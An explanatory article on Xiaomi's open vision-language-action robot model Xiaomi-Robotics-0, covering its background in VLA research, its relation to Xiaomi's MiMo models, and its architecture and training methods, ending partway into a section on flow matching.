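# Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Xiaomi's entry into open robot models

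## What is Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and what is a vision-language-action model?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robot arms. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and turns them into movement. Researchers call this kind of system a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars, released Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as a free download on 12 February 2026.

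Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced the release on the social network Weibo. The model has 4.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, it outperformed 30 other models in three suites of simulated tests. Lei also invited more people to join the robotics team in the post, GMT8 Press (2026) reported the same day. The team's technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) by Cai, Guo and colleagues, appeared on the preprint server arXiv a day later.

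Gasgoo, which covers the car industry, classifies the model as "embodied intelligence". Embodied AI perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, which can be a humanoid robot, a single arm or a self-driving car.

### Why programmers cannot write the movements by hand

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. On an assembly line the policy can be a fixed script, because the same part arrives in the same place every time. *π0* (2024), a paper from Physical Intelligence, a US company that builds AI models for robots, uses laundry to show where scripts fail. It explains that a robot can sometimes fold a flat T-shirt by repeating a stored set of motions, but a tangled pile can crumple in so many ways that the same motions no longer work. Unfamiliar objects cause the same problem, because coordinates written for one box in one spot don't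 work for a larger box, or for the same box turned on its side.

One partial remedy was to have a language model choose from a set of ready-made skills. The language model broke "clear the table" into steps, and separate controllers did the grasping and placing. The robot was still limited to the skills in the set. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes these systems from its definition of a VLA model. Under that definition, a model must take both images and a natural-language instruction as input, and it must generate the control commands directly instead of selecting a ready-made skill.

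In the notation of *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), a VLA policy is a function

aₜ = π(oₜ, l)

where oₜ is the observation at time t (the camera images, often with the robot's own joint readings), l is the instruction and aₜ is the resulting action. The instruction stays the same for the whole task. Only the observation changes, so everything that distinguishes the start of a job from its end has to come in through the cameras and the joint sensors.

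### From describing a scene to acting in it

Most VLA models start as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a typical VLM, an encoder turns each image into a list of numerical patches, a small connecting network converts those patches into the format a language model accepts, and the language model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A VLM can describe where the corners are in a photograph of a crumpled towel, but it has no way to pick one up.

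A vision-language-action (VLA) model adapts a vision-language model (VLM) to output robot movements. This lets it use what the VLM learned from images and text on the web, which are far more plentiful than robot data. *OpenVLA* (2024) put even the largest robot datasets of the time at 100,000 to one million examples. A model that has already learned from the web what a towel is does not have to learn it again from robot recordings. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi took an existing open VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and attached a second network that generates movement.

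The model learns its movements by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control (teleoperation) while software records the images, the joint readings and the operator's commands. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the operator's movement when given the same images and instruction. Xiaomi's team collected 400 hours of towel folding and 338 hours of taking Lego structures apart this way. If the model imitates the demonstrators well enough in similar situations, it will fold the towel, even though this training never scores it on that result.

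Training usually has two phases. Pre-training covers many robots and many tasks, and in Xiaomi's case also includes a large amount of ordinary image-and-text data. Post-training continues on one robot and the tasks it is meant to do. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for using both. Carefully selected demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them never learns to recover from one. Training only on the messier pre-training data teaches the model to recover but leaves it clumsy.

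### One instruction, from camera to joints

In Xiaomi's tests, the robot was a pair of arms with six joints each. The model received images from three cameras, one viewing the whole workspace and one on each wrist for close-ups. It also received a text instruction, such as "fold the towel", and the proprioceptive state, meaning the robot's own readings of its joints and grippers. Cai and colleagues describe no speech input, so separate speech-recognition software would first have to convert a spoken command to text.

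The VLM processes the three images and the sentence. The second network, a diffusion transformer, combines the VLM's intermediate results with the joint readings and generates the next second of movement as 30 small steps. Controllers in the arms then drive the motors through those steps. The model runs again with new images and the same sentence.

In the towel task, the robot must take a towel from a tray, flatten it, fold it in half twice, and put it on a separate pile area. The instruction mentions only the folding. Reaching and grasping best match the demonstrations while the images show towels in a tray, then flattening does once they show a crumpled cloth between the grippers, and so on until the folded towel is in its place.

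The same mechanism lets the robot handle some mishaps. In videos on Xiaomi's release page (Xiaomi, 2026), the robot flings a towel with one arm to expose a hidden corner and, after picking up two towels, returns one to the tray. A programmer writing a script would have to foresee each of these events and write a separate branch for it.

The one-second sequence is an action chunk, a short series of future movements that the model predicts in one pass. VLA models work in chunks because they are slow. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts one pass at 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the motors in a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A model that predicted only one step per pass would be 2.5 to 15 times too slow.

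The robot doesn't respond to new camera images while it carries out a chunk. If somebody tugs at the towel halfway through, the joints keep moving towards positions chosen before the tug. *Reflex* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to predict a long chunk but execute only the beginning before looking again. If a robot predicts 30 steps but executes only ten, at 30 steps a second, it reacts to new images three times a second, and a ten-second task takes 30 runs of the model instead of ten.

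### How the approach developed, 2023 to 2025

The name "vision-language-action model" dates from July 2023, when *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) presented a Google DeepMind model that treated movement as a kind of text. The researchers split each component of a movement (the gripper's shift along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and how far it opens) into 256 bins, and each bin number became a token in the vision-language model's vocabulary. The model could still answer questions about pictures, and when asked what the robot should do, it answered with a string of numbers.

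RT-2's strength was understanding requests. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it could choose a rock. Brohan and colleagues acknowledged that its physical skills were limited to those in the robot recordings. It was also far too large to run on a robot's onboard computer. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and produced one to three actions a second.

A group that included Stanford and Berkeley released OpenVLA in June 2024. It still represented actions as tokens but had only 7 billion parameters, and it was trained on 970,000 recorded demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Over 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2. It was a landmark because it was open, unlike the earlier models. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and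 Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls reproducibility a major barrier to research before OpenVLA.

Models described as "open" differ in how much is public. A model has open weights if anyone may download its trained parameters, whether or not the training data and training code are public. OpenVLA's own weights, training data and training code are all public, but it builds on a language model and image encoders whose developers released the weights but not the training data or training code. Xiaomi calls Xiaomi-Robotics-0 open source. It released the weights and the code for running the model in February, and added the post-training code in April.

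Writing actions as tokens has drawbacks. Cai and colleagues point to rounding, since a movement between two bins has to go into one of them, and *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) adds that discrete tokens limit smooth control. The rounding can be quite small, though. If one command can shift the gripper anywhere within a 10-centimetre range, each of 256 bins is about 0.4 millimetres wide.

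Speed looks like the bigger drawback. *OpenVLA* reports about six actions a second on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so a chunk of 30 steps would take it five seconds. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 generates its 30 steps in 80 milliseconds on the same card, about sixty times faster. The comparison favors Xiaomi, because OpenVLA is older and larger, its figure excludes the usual speed-up techniques, and later developers found ways to compress action tokens, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

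The alternative is to generate actions as continuous values. π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), released in October 2024, established this approach for VLAs. Its maker, Physical Intelligence, describes its aim as "a model that will control any robot to do any task" and lists Jeff Bezos and OpenAI among its backers. In lower case, "physical intelligence" is also a general term in the field, and Xiaomi uses it for combining perception, language understanding and real-time action in one system.

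π0 joins a VLM of 3 billion parameters to a much smaller network, the "action expert". This second network works by flow matching. It begins with random numbers, predicts the direction in which to shift them, and after ten such shifts has turned the noise into a chunk of 50 movements. It produces all 50 together, where a token model would have to spell them out one after another. That allowed control at up to 50 steps a second, enough for folding laundry.

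Physical Intelligence gave π0 a full score of 1 on shirt folding and OpenVLA a score of 0. Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, and it noted that OpenVLA's developers had mostly tested single-stage jobs such as putting an aubergine in a pot. The result supports the view that the tasks had become harder more than the view that action tokens cannot work.

For part of its next model, *π0.5*, the company went back to discrete tokens (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It used them in pre-training, where they make training simpler and more efficient, and switched to flow matching in post-training for fine control. π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase showed mobile robots doing housework, and the rest came from other robots, the web and related tasks. This is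 the best support so far for the idea that a robot model can learn most of what it needs from other kinds of data.

Xiaomi later used π0.5 as the outside baseline in its real-robot tests. By then, π0.5 was no longer Physical Intelligence's newest model, since the company had announced a successor, π*0.6, in November 2025. Physical Intelligence has since added π0.7, in April 2026, and in October it opened a test version of a service, similar to a paid developer platform, that lets outside users adapt its models to their own robots.

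Xiaomi-Robotics-0 belongs to this line of models. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the now common design as a VLM, mostly of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with an added component that produces the actions. Xiaomi's model follows this design and, like π0, uses flow matching. Cai and colleagues do claim a new way to keep the robot moving smoothly while the model computes its next chunk of actions.

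### What the release did not include

Xiaomi released software for people who already have robots. It did not announce a robot or a household product. To use the model, a laboratory needs its own robot arms and cameras, a suitable graphics card and, for a new robot or task, recordings for post-training.

The February model was not a controller for humanoids either. The physical tests in the technical report used only the pair of arms, on towels and Lego, and did not involve walking or balance. Xiaomi did show a humanoid, CyberOne, in 2022, and Stuff (2026) mentioned it when covering the release, adding that the company had been fairly quiet about robots since.

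Weeks later, on 2 March, Lei said that Xiaomi's humanoid robots had begun trial work in car factories, loading nuts and moving boxes, with Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as the base model, according to Taibo's *Lei Jun* (2026). Xiaomi had combined the model with further sensing and with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

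## How did Xiaomi come to robot models, and what part did MiMo play?

Xiaomi built robots for more than four years before it released a model to control them. It started in August 2021 with CyberDog, a four-legged robot sold to developers with open-source software. The humanoid CyberOne followed in August 2022 and a smaller CyberDog 2 a year later. The hard part in all three was walking and balance, whereas Xiaomi-Robotics-0 controls arms and grippers.

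Xiaomi made a larger bet on electric cars, which Lei Jun announced in March 2021. The first, the SU7 sedan, went on sale in March 2024 and is built in the company's own factory in Beijing. Xiaomi later used the factory to try out humanoid robots. Driver assistance also needs software that interprets camera images and plans movement, so the car business gave Xiaomi a second reason to develop embodied AI.

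The models came later, and they started with text.

### The first MiMo models

Xiaomi released MiMo-7B, the first model in its MiMo family, on 30 April 2025. It has 7 billion parameters, handles only text, and carries the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. According to the model card, *MiMo-7B-Base*, Xiaomi trained the model from scratch on about 25 trillion tokens. It then ran reinforcement learning on 130,000 math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on the AIME 2025 math competition (55.4% against 50.7%) but scored lower on graduate-level science questions (54.4% against 60.0%).

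Xiaomi added vision to MiMo in June 2025 with MiMo-VL-7B. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM of the usual design, with MiMo-7B as its language model. Xiaomi took the image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, a model by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Xiaomi (2025) reports 2.4 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The company made the weights available for download.

Xiaomi then adapted MiMo-VL to its own product lines. MiMo-VL-Miloco-7B interprets camera images for smart-home software, so that a home system can respond to what people are doing instead of following fixed rules. *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025) argues for a compact model that can run on a device in the home, to protect privacy and reduce delay. Xiaomi made MiMo-Embodied for robots and cars.

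### MiMo-Embodied, one model for robots and cars

Of the MiMo models, MiMo-Embodied is the closest to a robot model. Xiaomi released it in November 2025, three months before Xiaomi-Robotics-0. It is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and Xiaomi trained it starting from the MiMo-VL weights. The technical report, *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) by Hao, Zhou and colleagues, presents it as the first open model to cover both driving and robot tasks. Earlier models had specialized in one or the other.

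For robots, MiMo-Embodied learned to break a request into steps, judge where things are relative to each other, and predict affordances. An affordance is a possibility for action, such as the part of a spoon that a gripper could hold or a free patch of table where a cup would fit. For cars, it learned to describe a traffic scene, predict what other road users will do, and recommend a maneuver and justify it.

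The training had four stages. Xiaomi began with general image-and-text data plus robot tasks, and added driving data in the second stage. The third stage added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can calculate, such as whether a multiple-choice answer is correct or whether a point lands inside the outline of the right object.

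Hao and colleagues report that MiMo-Embodied set new records on 17 robot benchmarks and achieved strong results on 12 driving benchmarks. In their results tables, however, it has the highest score on only 10 of the 17 robot benchmarks, and on 9 of the 12 driving ones. It scores below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several tests of spatial understanding, and on Cosmos-Reason1, a planning test, it scores 56.8 against 66.4 for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Excluding the four proprietary models, it leads on 14 of the robot benchmarks and 10 of the driving ones, which is still very good for a model of this size.

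Some of MiMo-Embodied's leads are tiny. On Where2Place, a test of finding free space for an object, it scored 63.60 and the runner-up, RoboBrain 2.0, scored 63.59. Other leads look too large. On DRAMA, where a model must give the coordinates of the object that matters most to the driver, MiMo-Embodied scored 76.1 and most rivals scored zero or close to it. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored zero, although the 7-billion version scored 54.3. The larger version is unlikely to be that much worse at the task, so it probably gave its coordinates in a format that the scoring program didn't accept.

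The more interesting claim is that driving and robot training strengthen each other. Hao and colleagues tested it by training versions of the model on different data:

| Training added to MiMo-VL | Robot average | Driving average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in the four stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

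These numbers are weak evidence for the claim. Robot data did not improve driving, and driving data made the model worse at robot tasks. Mixing the two raised the robot score by 1.8 points over robot data alone but lowered the driving score by 2.2 points. Only the four-stage version improved on both, but it also includes the reasoning examples and the reinforcement learning, which could account for much of the gain. The results show that one model of 7 billion parameters can do both jobs well.

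MiMo-Embodied answers in text, and when the answer is a place, it gives a point in the image. It does not output motor commands, so a separate controller has to move the arm or the wheels to that point. In one demonstration, the model was told to take the third orange from the left in the first row and put it between the oranges in the bottom row. It marked the correct orange and the correct gap. To find a bed in a home, it marked a region on a floor map and then the bed in the robot's camera view. Hao and colleagues show the marked images but give no success rates for a robot picking up objects.

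Xiaomi fine-tuned versions of MiMo-Embodied to predict a car's path over the next four seconds from one front-camera image, the car's current state and a command such as "turn left". The best version scored 91.0 on NAVSIM, a public benchmark that combines safety, comfort and progress, compared with 90.4 for a similar planner called ReCogDrive. In that version, a diffusion network takes the vision-language model's internal results as input and generates the path. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 uses a similar arrangement to control robot arms.

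Xiaomi also tested MiMo-Embodied on the company's own recordings of expert human drivers. It predicted the drivers' paths more accurately than Qwen2.5-VL did after the same fine-tuning, especially in turns, in lane changes and when passing obstacles. The test measured only how far the predicted path was from the one the human took, and no car drove itself.

A path is also only a plan, which other software must convert into steering and braking. MiMo-Embodied is therefore not a VLA model. Hao and colleagues say their next step is VLA models for robots and cars.

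### Luo Fuli and the case for the physical world

Luo Fuli, who leads the MiMo team, is one of the core contributors to MiMo-Embodied. She had worked on a multilingual language model at Alibaba's research academy, and then at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where she was a core contributor to DeepSeek-V2. Media reports in late 2024 said Lei was recruiting her for tens of millions of yuan a year, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model*. Her move to Xiaomi became public in November 2025, after the release of MiMo-7B and MiMo-VL.

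In her first public talk for Xiaomi, at a partner conference in mid-December 2025, Luo argued that real intelligence has to interact with the physical world as well as process language. Animals could sense and move long before they could speak, but AI developers started with language. Chang and Hsiao report in *Xiaomi unveils MiMo-V2-Flash open-source model to enhance human-car-home ecosystem* that she called this a kind of reverse evolution, which limits how well the models understand complex environments.

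She said large models can solve Olympiad problems or imitate Shakespeare but don't grasp something as basic as why things fall. She wanted future systems to build a "physical model" of the world by perceiving, simulating and interacting with real environments. According to zhangxinyue's report of the talk, the devices she had in mind included smart glasses and home appliances.

The argument has some force, because a model that can describe a towel may not be able to fold it. But the gravity example overstates the problem, as RT-2 showed in 2023 when it chose a rock to use as a hammer. Xiaomi's own robot model also learned in the order that Luo called backwards, with text and images first and movement afterwards, and so far this has worked better than her analogy would suggest.

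The model that Luo presented at the same event, MiMo-V2-Flash, is a language model built for coding, reasoning and agent tasks, in which it uses software tools over many steps. It has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token, and Xiaomi's *Introducing MiMo-V2-Flash* puts its speed at 150 tokens a second. Xiaomi released the weights, including those of the base model, under the MIT license and contributed the code for running it to SGLang, an open-source project. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 73.4%, which Xiaomi reported as the best result for an open model at the time.

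Chang and Hsiao report that Xiaomi planned to put MiMo into its cars, phones and connected home devices. Robots were not on that list.

### Why MiMo is not inside the robot model

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 contains no MiMo weights. Its base, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, accounts for roughly 4.4 billion of its 4.7 billion parameters. Xiaomi trained the base further on robot data and trained the movement network from scratch. It also used Qwen3-VL to relabel image descriptions and question-and-answer examples for the training data.

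The robot model came after MiMo, and Xiaomi released the weights of both, but it is not derived from MiMo. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* has 23 authors, five of whom had worked on MiMo-Embodied, including Hangjun Ye, one of its core contributors. Long Chen, who led the MiMo-Embodied project, is not among the 23, and neither is Luo. It would therefore be misleading to say that Xiaomi's MiMo team moved from language to robots.

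Cai and colleagues don't mention MiMo in their report or explain why they chose Qwen3-VL, and Xiaomi does not appear to have explained the choice anywhere else. The robotics team must have known about MiMo-Embodied, since five people are authors on both papers.

MiMo-V2-Flash was never a realistic candidate, because it is a text model and too large for the graphics card in Xiaomi's robot tests. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 309 gigabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 such cards. The model is faster because it uses only 15 billion parameters at a time, but all 309 billion still have to be available.

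MiMo-VL and MiMo-Embodied were the realistic alternatives to Qwen3-VL-4B, and Xiaomi doesn't seem to have rejected them for being worse at robot-related reasoning. Hao and colleagues report that MiMo-Embodied scored 46.75% on ERQA, a set of 400 questions about physical situations, and 84.2% on AI2D, which tests the reading of scientific diagrams. Cai and colleagues report 40.0% and 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The two teams may have run the tests differently, and MiMo-Embodied is the larger model.

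Model size is a better explanation. Xiaomi's robotics team was aiming for speed, and a 7-billion-parameter model would take longer to generate each chunk of movement than a 4-billion-parameter model.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the team kept using Qwen when it built larger models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the report on the July successor, describes three versions whose vision-language parts have 2.1, 4.4 and 8.8 billion parameters. All three use Qwen3-VL, and the largest is bigger than MiMo-Embodied. The team wanted to measure how performance changes as a model grows, which is easier within one model family, so it may have chosen Qwen3-VL for its range of sizes. MiMo-VL and MiMo-Embodied came only in the 7-billion size.

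Xiaomi also used an Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-27B, to prepare the July model's training data. Qwen wrote descriptions for more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. Another Xiaomi model, Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, generates robot scenes and videos and is built on EMU3.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The robotics team seems to choose whichever open base model suits the job, regardless of who made it.

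This is sensible engineering, because Alibaba had already paid for the expensive general training and Xiaomi could focus on robot data and smooth movement. But it makes the release poor evidence for MiMo's strength, and it leaves Xiaomi's robot models dependent, for now, on other companies continuing to release good small models.

### Where MiMo stands now

MiMo has grown quickly since the robot release, and mostly in the direction of very large models for coding and agent work. The main versions are:

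| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion | Open, MIT |
| MiMo-VL-7B | June 2025 | 7 billion | Open |
| MiMo-Embodied | November 2025 | 7 billion | Open |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion (15 billion active) | Open, MIT |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | Over 1 trillion (42 billion active) | Closed |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Closed |
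| MiMo-V2.5 | April 2026 | 310 billion (15 billion active) | Open, MIT |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion (42 billion active) | Open, MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | 310 billion (15 billion active) | Open, MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion (42 billion active) | Open, MIT |

Xiaomi released the closed MiMo models five weeks after Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Before the official launch on 18 March, it had offered an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, under the name Hunter Alpha, and some users mistook it for a new DeepSeek model. Developers could use V2-Pro, V2-Omni (which also accepts images, video and audio) and the speech model MiMo-V2-TTS only through online services. Luo said the company intended to open a variant of V2-Pro but gave no date.

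Xiaomi ended this short closed period in April by launching the V2.5 series under the MIT license. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the license allows commercial use and further training without extra permission. It also reports that the smaller V2.5 model has Xiaomi's own vision and audio encoders, so this line, unlike MiMo-VL, does not depend on Alibaba for vision.

Xiaomi released V2.6 on 22 September, again with open weights. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) describes both versions as natively multimodal, meaning they handle inputs such as images as well as text. A month later the company withdrew V2.5 from its online service and moved customers to V2.6, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Anyone who has downloaded the V2.5 weights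 can keep using them.

TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, that Xiaomi promoted Luo to level 22, its top job level, in September. She has said that the next generation, MiMo-V3, will have a new architecture. TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026) reports that its core technology is meant to reduce the computing resources needed to process long inputs. That should help most with long coding and agent tasks. A small model is more useful for a robot arm, whose next second of movement must be computed within a fraction of a second, and the V2.5 and V2.6 models all have at least 310 billion parameters.

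## How does the model turn images and instructions into movement?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 consists of a vision-language model (VLM), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and a diffusion transformer (DiT) that generates the action chunks. The DiT has 16 layers and about 0.3 billion of the model's 4.7 billion parameters. The action expert in Black and colleagues' π0 is about the same size, with 300 million parameters.

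The DiT reads the VLM's stored intermediate results, the KV cache, rather than a written command such as "grasp the left corner". The VLM produces no text while the robot is working.

### What the DiT reads

A transformer turns each piece of its input (a word, or a patch of an image) into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In each layer, every token produces three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

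attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matches into weights.

In Xiaomi's model, each of the 30 future movement steps is also a token. The token for the tenth step might match strongly with the image patches around a towel's corner. It then takes in their values, which hold what the VLM has computed about that part of the picture.

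The DiT uses the KV cache (the stored keys and values) from the VLM's last 16 layers, one for each DiT layer. Cai and colleagues chose this arrangement to reduce delay.

The cache also saves time. The images and the instruction stay the same while the model generates one chunk, so the VLM runs once and only the small DiT runs repeatedly. Xiaomi gives a total of 80 milliseconds without a breakdown, but Black and colleagues timed the parts of π0 on the same type of graphics card. Processing three images and the rest of the observation took 46 milliseconds, and ten passes through the action network took 27. Without a cache, the large network would have run in all ten passes, and the total would have been about 490 milliseconds instead of 73.

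The DiT also receives the robot's joint and gripper readings and the unfinished movement, which small networks convert into tokens. Xiaomi puts an attention sink, a token with no content from the cameras or the robot, in front of these. A token's attention weights must add up to one even when no other token is relevant to it, and the sink can absorb that weight harmlessly. Cai and colleagues added the sink to keep attention stable during training.

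In the DiT, each step of movement can attend to earlier steps but not later ones, whereas π0 lets all its steps attend to each other. Xiaomi's design follows the order of time, but the start of a reach also depends on where the reach should end, so it isn't obvious which design is better.

### "Mixture of transformers", and the brain comparison

Xiaomi calls this architecture a mixture of transformers. The term comes from *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Stanford and Meta. An ordinary transformer processes every token with the same weights. Liang and colleagues used separate weights for text, images and speech, but kept a single attention operation across all three. Their 7-billion-parameter model for generating text and images matched an ordinary transformer's performance while using 55.8% as much computation in training.

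In a mixture of transformers, the type of token determines which weights process it. In Xiaomi's model, images and words go through the VLM's weights, and joint readings and movements go through the DiT's. The similar-sounding "mixture of experts" instead uses a trained router to send each token to a particular part of the network.

Xiaomi uses the term "mixture-of-transformers" a little loosely, since movement tokens can attend to image and word tokens but not the other way around. If images and words also attended to movements, their keys and values would change every time the DiT ran, and the model could not reuse the cache. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the July successor as a mixture-of-transformers too.

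Gizmochina calls the VLM the "brain" and the DiT the "Action Expert", and some press coverage calls the DiT the cerebellum, after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. These names roughly describe the division of labor, but a cerebellum corrects movements continuously, using signals from the body. The DiT gets one set of joint readings per chunk, and it can't start until the VLM has finished. It is also the only part that generates movement when the robot is running, so it does more than carry out a plan the VLM has already made.

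### The training data

The robot data amounts to about 200 million timesteps. A timestep is one moment in a recording, with its images, joint readings and the operator's command. Some of it comes from open datasets, such as DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings from many real settings, and the data used to train MolmoAct, another robot model. The rest is the 738 hours of Lego and towel recordings that Xiaomi made by teleoperation.

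At 30 timesteps a second, the rate Xiaomi uses on its own robot, those hours come to about 80 million timesteps, or two-fifths of the robot data. Much of the pre-training was therefore probably on the same two tasks that Xiaomi later used for its real-robot tests, even though this stage is supposed to make the model broad. The open datasets do add other robots and tasks.

The dataset is also fairly small. At the same rate, its 200 million timesteps would be about 1,850 hours, or somewhat more if the open datasets recorded fewer steps a second. By comparison, Black and colleagues pre-trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours.

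Xiaomi added more than 80 million examples of images with text, partly from general collections and partly from the robot recordings. The general examples are meant to preserve what the VLM has already learned. The robot examples train it on views from a robot's cameras, especially those on the wrists, which look quite different from most web photographs.

Cai and colleagues describe four kinds of example, most of them with labels made or revised by software:

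| Kind of example | What the model learns | How Xiaomi labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | To find the object that a phrase refers to | Cross-checked three existing systems: Grounded SAM, Grounding DINO 1.5 and LLMDet |
| Visual question answering | To answer questions about an image | Had existing VLMs relabel the data |
| Captioning | To describe an image | Had existing VLMs relabel the data |
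| Embodied reasoning and planning | To answer questions about a robot's scene, plan a task, and predict the path of a point | Had existing VLMs generate examples from robot recordings |

Using software made it practical to label this much data, but the method has drawbacks. Comparing three detection systems can catch a mistake that only one makes, but not a mistake they share. Labels from Qwen3-VL, the model family that Xiaomi was training, should help the model keep the abilities it already has, but they are less likely to teach it something new.

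### Teaching the VLM about movement

Qwen3-VL had no training in controlling Xiaomi's robot, so pre-training begins with this vision-language model alone. It receives images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings, and learns to predict the chunk of movement the operator chose.

The difficulty is that operators do not always choose the same movement. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and a towel. In half of the recordings the operator passes 10 centimetres to the left of the mug, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. Let x be the sideways position that the model predicts, with left as negative. A common way to train a model by imitation is to minimize the squared error, which on average is

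½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

This is smallest at x = 0, the average of the two recorded routes, so the model learns to drive the gripper straight into the mug even though both routes avoided it.

Xiaomi measures the absolute error instead of the squared error, and this alone doesn't solve the problem. The average absolute error is

½|x + 10| + ½|x − 10|

which equals 10 for every x from −10 to 10. The collision is no longer the best answer, but it scores just as well as either safe route. If 60% of the operators had gone left, the absolute error would favor the left route. An even split gives the model no reason to avoid the mug.

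Xiaomi uses Choice Policies, a method from *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model predicts N candidate action chunks at once and a score for each. Training compares every candidate with what the operator did and updates only the closest one.

In the mug example, suppose two candidates start at −1 and +2. In the first recording, the operator went left, to −10. The candidates are 9 and 12 centimetres away, so training moves only the closer one, at −1, a little further left. In the next recording, the operator went right, to +10. Now the candidate at +2 is closer, so training moves that one to the right. After many recordings, one candidate ends up near −10 and the other near +10. If training had updated both candidates every time, nothing would have pushed either one toward a single route.

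The scores are for choosing between the candidates. On a robot there is no operator's movement to compare the candidates with, so the model also learns to predict each candidate's error. Qi and colleagues have the robot carry out the candidate with the smallest predicted error.

In their experiments, a humanoid robot had to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and insert it into a dishwasher rack, with the model producing five candidate movements at each point. The robot inserted the plate in 7 of 10 attempts when it used the scores to choose, 3 of 10 when it chose at random, and 0 of 10 when it averaged the five candidates. The candidates had also specialized on their own, with one mostly used for reaching and handing over and another for grasping.

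The same experiments suggest that averaging does less harm in practice than the mug example implies. Ordinary imitation with squared error, the method that should suffer from averaging, still inserted the plate in 5 of 10 attempts. A diffusion policy, which generates movements from noise much as Xiaomi's DiT does, also succeeded in 5 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 5 and 7 successes could easily be luck.

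To apply the method, Cai and colleagues add one token to the VLM's input for each step of the chunk, and one more for the scores. Each step's token produces N versions of that step, and the score token produces N scores.

Xiaomi then discards all of these outputs, because in the finished robot the DiT generates the movements instead of choosing between candidates. Training the VLM to predict candidates was a way to change the VLM itself. To predict movements well, it has to represent details that a caption would leave out, such as the exact angle of a towel's edge, and the DiT can later read these from the KV cache.

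### Keeping the VLM's other skills

Training a model on new data can erase abilities it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a VLM is trained only on robot movements, nothing in that training preserves the weights it needs to read a label or recognize a bird.

Xiaomi therefore mixes the two kinds of data when training the VLM, with one image-and-text example for every six robot examples. A pre-training batch of 32,768 contains about 4,700 image-and-text examples and 28,000 robot examples. On the image-and-text examples, the VLM predicts the next token of the answer, as it did in its original training.

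Xiaomi had about 2.5 robot timesteps for every image-and-text example but sampled six, so the training mix favors robot data more than the dataset sizes would. This makes sense if the goal is to teach the model a new skill and only maintain its old ones. The image-and-text data is still necessary, since a version that Xiaomi trained without any could no longer answer questions about pictures.

### Generating movement from noise

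Xiaomi next trains the DiT on all of the robot data, starting from random weights. It uses flow matching, the method π0 also uses to turn random numbers into movement.

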